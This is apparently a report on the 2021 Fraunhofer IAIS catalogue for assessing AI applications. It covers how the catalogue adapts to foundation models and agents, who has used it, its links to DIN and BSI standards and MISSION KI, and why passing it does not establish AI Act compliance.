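The catalogue dates from 2021, before most companies began building products on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. In the Fraunhofer IAIS white paper *Vertrauenswürdige KI-Anwendungen mit Foundation-Modellen entwickeln*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) argue that the catalogue's method can in principle still be used. Several of them, including Poretschkin, also wrote the catalogue.

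They argue that developers can show that a specific application is trustworthy, but not that a foundation model is trustworthy in general, because a model that can perform an open-ended range of tasks would need unlimited evidence. Conflicts between dimensions, such as accuracy and fairness, also have no general solution, because the right balance depends on the use. The level of risk depends on the use too. If software that detects people misses someone, the error matters far more when the software helps to run a driverless train than when it switches on a porch light.

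The developers therefore begin by defining what the application should do and which inputs it should handle. Mock and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads a description of someone turning a coin over and works out which side is up. If the developers limit it to descriptions with at most two turns, a description with three falls outside its domain, and they need not show that the model gets the answer right. They then analyse the risks, choose metrics, compare foundation models using public benchmarks, select data, and test the finished application. They need test cases from their own field as well as benchmarks, because a model that summarises general texts well may still do badly on legal documents.

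Mock and colleagues also accept that tests before launch are not enough. An application may use outside systems while it runs, for example through plug-ins, and its foundation model may later be updated. Nobody can check at launch how those systems or updates will behave. Developers should therefore plan tests during operation and include those plans in the evidence that the application is trustworthy.

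Limiting the claim to one application makes the problem manageable and is the most convincing part of the white paper. This approach works less well for a general-purpose assistant, whose selling point is that users can ask it almost anything. The paper also reports no trial of its proposed method, so it gives no evidence of how well the method works in practice.

### Frequent updates and agents

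If a provider replaces the underlying model every few weeks, a yearly check under the catalogue will miss most versions. A company that rents the model also can't save the model's training data or inspect each training step, which the catalogue's "control of dynamics" measures require for incremental training. The company can keep a fixed set of tests for its own application and run them whenever the model changes, if the provider announces the change or lets customers stay on an older version.

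This favours automated tests over questions that people answer by hand, and some newer certification schemes move in that direction. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a scheme that aims to keep a system compliant throughout its life, using the task-tracking software Jira and methods from machine-learning operations, the routine work of releasing and monitoring models. Bena (2025), in *New Paper Accepted*, presents an early version of a scheme whose catalogue specifies which controls to carry out for each property and at which stage of the life cycle. That could help with the lack of guidance that the Graz team complained about. However, automated checks only find the faults that someone has thought to test for.

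Agents are harder to assess. An agent carries out a task in several steps, often by combining models with other software, such as a search tool or a company's email system. The catalogue has no method for assessing how components interact, which is a serious gap when the system is an agent.

An assessor has to test a whole agent to find out how often it makes mistakes, even if each of its models has been tested separately. Suppose an agent uses one model to read an invoice, another to decide whether to pay it and a third to check the decision, and each is right 95% of the time in separate tests. If their errors are independent, all three will be right about 86% of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.857). How often the agent pays the wrong amount also depends on the third model, which might catch most of the others' mistakes or might make its own mistakes on the same misleading invoices.

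Agents also make it harder to define the application's domain, because they may choose their own intermediate steps and meet inputs their developers did not foresee. Autonomy and control, the dimension covering how much a system may do without a person, is the only one of the six without a "control of dynamics" risk area. It includes measures for operation, but assessors would have to decide for themselves how to check whether an agent has gradually taken on more than its developers intended.

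The 2026 Graz trial offers little guidance on assessing agents, because it involved a single model that sorts faces into four categories. An assessor could still use the catalogue to identify an agent's risks and examine each of its models, but would have to design the tests of the complete system and repeat them whenever a component changed.

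## Who has used the catalogue, and what has it changed in AI auditing?

Nobody appears to have published an independent count of the catalogue's users. A few organisations and researchers have described in detail how they used it, but the broadest claims about its popularity come from Fraunhofer IAIS, which sells AI assessments. The catalogue's influence on later tools and standards is also hard to measure because many of them involve the same people. A shared author does not prove influence, so any claim of influence needs to identify what the later document took from the catalogue.

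### Companies and researchers who have used it

The two Graz trials are the most detailed published applications of the catalogue by people outside Fraunhofer. They show that outsiders can use it, but they covered only one art installation and reveal little about what companies do.

The best-documented company is BITMARCK, an IT provider that serves more than 80% of Germany's statutory health insurers. *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for building trustworthiness checks into everyday development. In one chapter, Sermad Abbas, a data scientist at BITMARCK, explains how the company uses the method.

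BITMARCK's teams write the kind of AI profile that begins an assessment under the catalogue. They start each profile early in a project and update it for as long as the system exists. The company uses parts of these profiles for an inventory of its AI systems and their risk classes under the AI Act.

The teams also complete "decision records" at the start of each phase of a project, from the first idea to live operation. In a fictional example, a team considers whether its system could disadvantage any group of people. The system uses personal data and could learn a bias during training, so the team rates the risk as medium. It decides to check the training data, the training process and the outputs for bias, and to quantify the financial risk. The record states who made the decision and why, so an auditor can follow the reasoning later.

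Developers can derive such questions from any AI assessment catalogue, so the records are weaker evidence of the Fraunhofer catalogue's influence than the profiles are. Still, Daniel Cebe, a product owner at BITMARCK, says they help teams consider all six dimensions.

BITMARCK wanted to keep the extra work for developers small, so it replaced a published list of more than 50 questions for documenting its data with a form of mostly checkboxes and tables. The form is easier to complete and update.

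BITMARCK's account is good evidence that a company uses parts of the catalogue's method, but BITMARCK worked with Fraunhofer IAIS on this, and the account appears in one of the project's own white papers. It also describes how a company organises its own development rather than how an outside assessor reaches a verdict.

### The Audi guide

The carmaker Audi commissioned two other Fraunhofer institutes, IPA and IAO, to help it introduce AI in production. They used car-body welding as their example. Audi workers check weld points with ultrasound, and the planned system would use data from the welding process to select suspicious points for them to examine. According to Fraunhofer IPA's press release, *Neuer Leitfaden für den sicheren KI-Einsatz bei Audi* (2023), the resulting guide has about 40 pages and draws on the draft AI Act, the Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue and a white paper by TÜV Austria.

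The researchers published a general version of the guide. Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, call the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI that they know of, but add that its size can make it "cumbersome" for practitioners. They also object that, because each dimension has its own chapter, developers who want to check all the measures that concern data have to consult all six chapters.

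Their alternative consists of four "cards", standard forms for documenting the use case, the data, the model and its operation. Developers of a hiring tool could use the data card to record where the applicants' data came from and how they prepared it. In the catalogue, they would have to look for the relevant measures under fairness, data protection, reliability and so on.

Brajovic and colleagues credit the catalogue for ideas such as starting with a summary of the use case and, where possible, processing the training and test data separately so that information does not leak between them. They also cite other sources for both ideas. For the risk assessment, they used the High-Level Expert Group's seven requirements instead of the catalogue's six dimensions.

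The researchers interviewed certification experts, developers and employees whose work the AI would affect. The employees mainly wanted to take part in development to see for themselves that the system worked. They also wanted understandable reasons for its outputs. Certification bodies wanted developers to justify using AI when a simpler method might be enough. The cards therefore include a section on involving affected people and a question about why classical approaches are not enough.

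This is clearer evidence of influence than a shared author, because the proposal identifies what it borrowed. Brajovic and colleagues also say the catalogue came up in their discussions with organisations working on AI standards, which suggests some specialists already took it seriously in 2023. But IPA and IAO belong to the same research organisation as Fraunhofer IAIS, so their praise is not fully independent.

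### Pilot assessments and the "gold standard"

In February 2025, Fraunhofer IAIS said the catalogue had become "a kind of gold standard" in Germany. It said that many companies already used the catalogue to assess AI systems and that the catalogue had entered international standardisation, but it named neither the companies nor the standards. The institute made these claims while announcing its new department for AI assessments, so it had an obvious reason to stress the catalogue's success.

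In the same announcement, Poretschkin said the institute had examined a large number of applications from various companies and industries, but he gave no figure, and his statement is equally hard to check. In the catalogue's foreword, Andreas Pinkwart, whose ministry funded the project, called the pilot assessments successful, which is also hard to check. There does not seem to be a public report on which companies took part, what the assessors examined or whether any application failed.

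Fraunhofer IAIS's sales page, *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*, describes work for two unnamed clients. For a large international company, the institute compared frameworks for assessing AI risk. For a technology corporation, it is developing software that finds and reduces bias in the training data of language models. Neither description mentions an assessment with the catalogue.

Companies have good reason to keep such assessments confidential, since a useful report would list their product's weaknesses. The assessments may therefore have taken place, but without names, outsiders cannot tell how many there were, how thorough they were or what changed because of them.

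### What the BSI's and DIN's involvement means

The BSI, a government agency, partnered with the project but does not appear to have endorsed the catalogue or told companies to use it. The partnership shows that the agency considered the work worth supporting, and it gave the project access to the agency's experience of testing IT.

The BSI has instead continued to develop its own criteria. It says that its Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2019, is responsible for coordinating the creation of test criteria, methods and tools for auditors. It describes AIC4, its catalogue for AI cloud services, as a first result. In 2023 it issued a tender, *Projekt 587 TP 1*, for drawing up and trying out test criteria for AI in finance.

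That work led to the BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025). According to the consultancy d-fine, it has almost 100 criteria in ten areas. Each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools and references to existing rules. The project team developed and validated the criteria using real cases from the financial sector.

The finance catalogue may owe something to the BSI's work with Fraunhofer IAIS, but the agency's announcement mentions only the AI Act. The BSI still saw a need for a specialised catalogue alongside the general one. A bank choosing between the two would probably find the BSI's more convenient because it already links the criteria to financial regulation.

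DIN's partnership in the project does not make the catalogue a DIN standard. In its business plan for a document on AI testing tools, DIN (2024) says it always takes a neutral position on content. It organises the process and checks that participants follow the rules, while the participants decide what the document requires.

### From the catalogue to testing tools

The project has also developed software for testing AI. Fraunhofer IAIS's 2023 white paper *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern* distinguishes three levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an assessor examines documentation, for example with the catalogue. At the second, qualified examiners also run technical tests. The highest adds a formal argument that the developers have dealt with all the AI risks, although researchers have not yet established how to produce one for every kind of model.

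The institute uses its own catalogue as an example of the lowest level, even though the catalogue also allows independent tests. The project's tools are supposed to supply the technical evidence for the second level.

One of them, AIBench, compares several models on the same task. It repeats the tests and checks whether the differences between models are statistically significant, since one model can beat another by luck in a single run. Another tool, ScrutinAI, helps an analyst find patterns in a model's mistakes. For example, an analyst who suspects that a pedestrian detector often misses people who are partly hidden can select the relevant images and check whether the detector does worse on them. The tools run within a common software framework that stores the versions of models, data and tests, so that someone else can repeat the assessment.

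The white paper takes the main risks in each dimension from the catalogue and refers readers to it for details. This is a direct link, but an institute building on its own work does not show that other auditors have changed their methods.

Choosing the right test remains a problem. Pintz, Schmitz and colleagues (2025) propose a systematic way to do this in *Navigating the Landscape of AI Test Methods Using Taxonomy-Based Selection*. They point out that the parties to an independent assessment may have conflicting interests when selecting tests. A company might prefer a test that its product will pass. The project funded this work too, and most of the researchers are at Fraunhofer IAIS.

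### DIN SPEC 92006

The project's clearest effect on standards is DIN SPEC 92006, which sets requirements for tools used to test AI. A DIN SPEC requires less agreement than a full standard. A temporary consortium writes it under DIN's rules, with members from at least three organisations. The members do not have to represent different interest groups, and they can make decisions by a simple majority of the votes cast.

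Poretschkin initiated the document, and his colleague Fabian Malms led the consortium. The Zertifizierte KI grant covered DIN's costs. The other members included the testing companies DEKRA Digital and TÜV AI.Lab, the AI testing firm QuantPi and Germany's national metrology institute, so the document did not reflect only Fraunhofer's view. Work began in April 2024 and was supposed to take about a year, but the published edition is dated February 2026 (DIN, 2026).

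According to DIN's table of contents, the document requires testing tools to be correct, reliable and protected against tampering, among other things, and their results to be traceable and reproducible. It also introduces "AI testing tool cards", which describe what a tool tests, what data it needs and how much access to the model it requires. An auditor could use these cards to rule out a tool that needs a model's internal parameters when the provider offers access only to the model's outputs.

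It is much less clear what the document took from the catalogue. *DIN SPEC 92006* (Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the German Standardization Roadmap on AI, which called for criteria for testing tools. Only two of the document's 25 authors also wrote the catalogue. The business plan lists related standards and committees, but not the catalogue. The finished document has a section on dimensions of trustworthiness, but so many frameworks use such dimensions that this is weak evidence of the catalogue's influence.

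DIN SPEC 92006 also differs from the catalogue in what it covers. The scope published by DIN excludes tools for checking an AI system's documentation, and Fraunhofer IAIS recommends the catalogue for that kind of assessment. The specification is therefore good evidence that the project has contributed to standardisation, but weak evidence that the catalogue has.

### The symposium and MISSION KI

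Fraunhofer IAIS has also brought together people who assess AI. *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments*, edited by Görge, Haedecke and two colleagues, all from the institute, collects the papers from a meeting in Cologne in autumn 2024. It includes the comparison by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues that criticised the catalogue's definition of transparency, so the symposium was not just promotional. But contributors do not necessarily use the catalogue.

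At a workshop on machine-readable standards in November 2024, Maximilian Pintz of Fraunhofer IAIS presented the idea of using test platforms to automate assessments. The slides are in *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024) from DKE, the German standards body for electrical engineering and information technology. The talk brought the institute's ideas to people who write standards, but it is not evidence that they adopted them.

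MISSION KI offers better evidence of the catalogue's influence. In November 2025 the initiative presented a voluntary quality standard for low-risk AI and an online portal for applying it. VDE developed the standard with Fraunhofer IAIS, the audit firm PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub, according to its press release *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). The whole initiative, which belongs to the national engineering academy acatech, has 32 million euros of federal funding, according to the German version of the release, *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025).

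The MISSION KI standard has six quality dimensions, including transparency, non-discrimination and reliability. A protection needs analysis determines which requirements matter most for a particular use, and a final report shows how far the system meets them. These features closely resemble the catalogue's, and Fraunhofer IAIS says that MISSION KI builds on the catalogue and continues its work.

The catalogue probably shaped the MISSION KI standard, given their similar structure, the institute's part in the work and its explicit statement. However, VDE's release does not mention the catalogue, and MISSION KI could have taken the protection needs analysis directly from the BSI's method for ordinary IT security.

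Companies are meant to apply the standard themselves. This could bring the catalogue's approach to start-ups that cannot afford a long assessment. VDE suggests that they could show the resulting report to investors or public buyers, but a buyer would still need to ask whether anyone independent had checked the answers.

### Auditors who start from other documents

At least one German certifier bases its public requirements for AI on documents other than the catalogue. TÜV Saarland, a testing and certification company, offers a seal for AI applications. TÜV Saar's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), which sets out the requirements, names ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act as the basis for a possible assessment. The first points to check are whether the product is an AI system and whether it involves a practice that the Act forbids. This suggests that the catalogue is not the standard basis for AI assessments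 in Germany, since certifiers would presumably refer to it if it were.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Unlike the catalogue, which is mainly used to test products, the standard is mainly used to test processes.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard, has the advantage of belonging to a formal certification system. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. The catalogue has no equivalent rules on who is competent to issue a certificate. A certifier that wants customers abroad to recognise its work therefore has a practical reason to start from ISO/IEC 42001, even if it considers the catalogue's technical advice better.

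Industry-specific guidance also relies on rules that companies already have to follow. The German Association of the Automotive Industry's 2026 guide to AI in quality management relates its terms to an international standard on AI terminology, the AI Act and the industry's existing quality standards, according to its contents list (VDA 2026). BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, framed its non-binding guidance on AI risks around DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

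People at these organisations may have consulted the catalogue without citing it, and auditors may use it for ideas, especially when choosing metrics. But these examples count against the "gold standard" description, which suggests a common reference point that others would be expected to name.

### Why the catalogue cannot establish compliance with the AI Act

A company cannot prove that it complies with the AI Act by passing an assessment with the catalogue. Under the Act, a high-risk system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to satisfy the requirements the standard covers. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The catalogue is a guideline from a research institute, so it creates no such presumption. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically create one either.

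The catalogue's contents do not fully match the law either. It relies on the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act and mainly concerns individual AI applications. The final Act also places duties on the provider as an organisation, such as running a quality management system. A company whose hiring tool passed the catalogue's assessment would still have to meet these duties and complete the conformity assessment. It could reuse the test reports and documentation as evidence, which may save considerable work.

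The harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail that the Act leaves out, as Fraunhofer IAIS pointed out in its white paper on testing tools. It also noted that the Commission had specifically asked for a standard on conformity assessment. The standards are still coming out piecemeal. In July 2026, for example, DIN (2026) issued the German version of EN ISO/IEC 12792, a European standard that classifies the information needed to make AI systems transparent. A published standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the Commission has also cited it in the Official Journal.

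Companies now have longer to prepare for the Act's main duties on high-risk systems, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. Older papers often give the previous start date of August 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.
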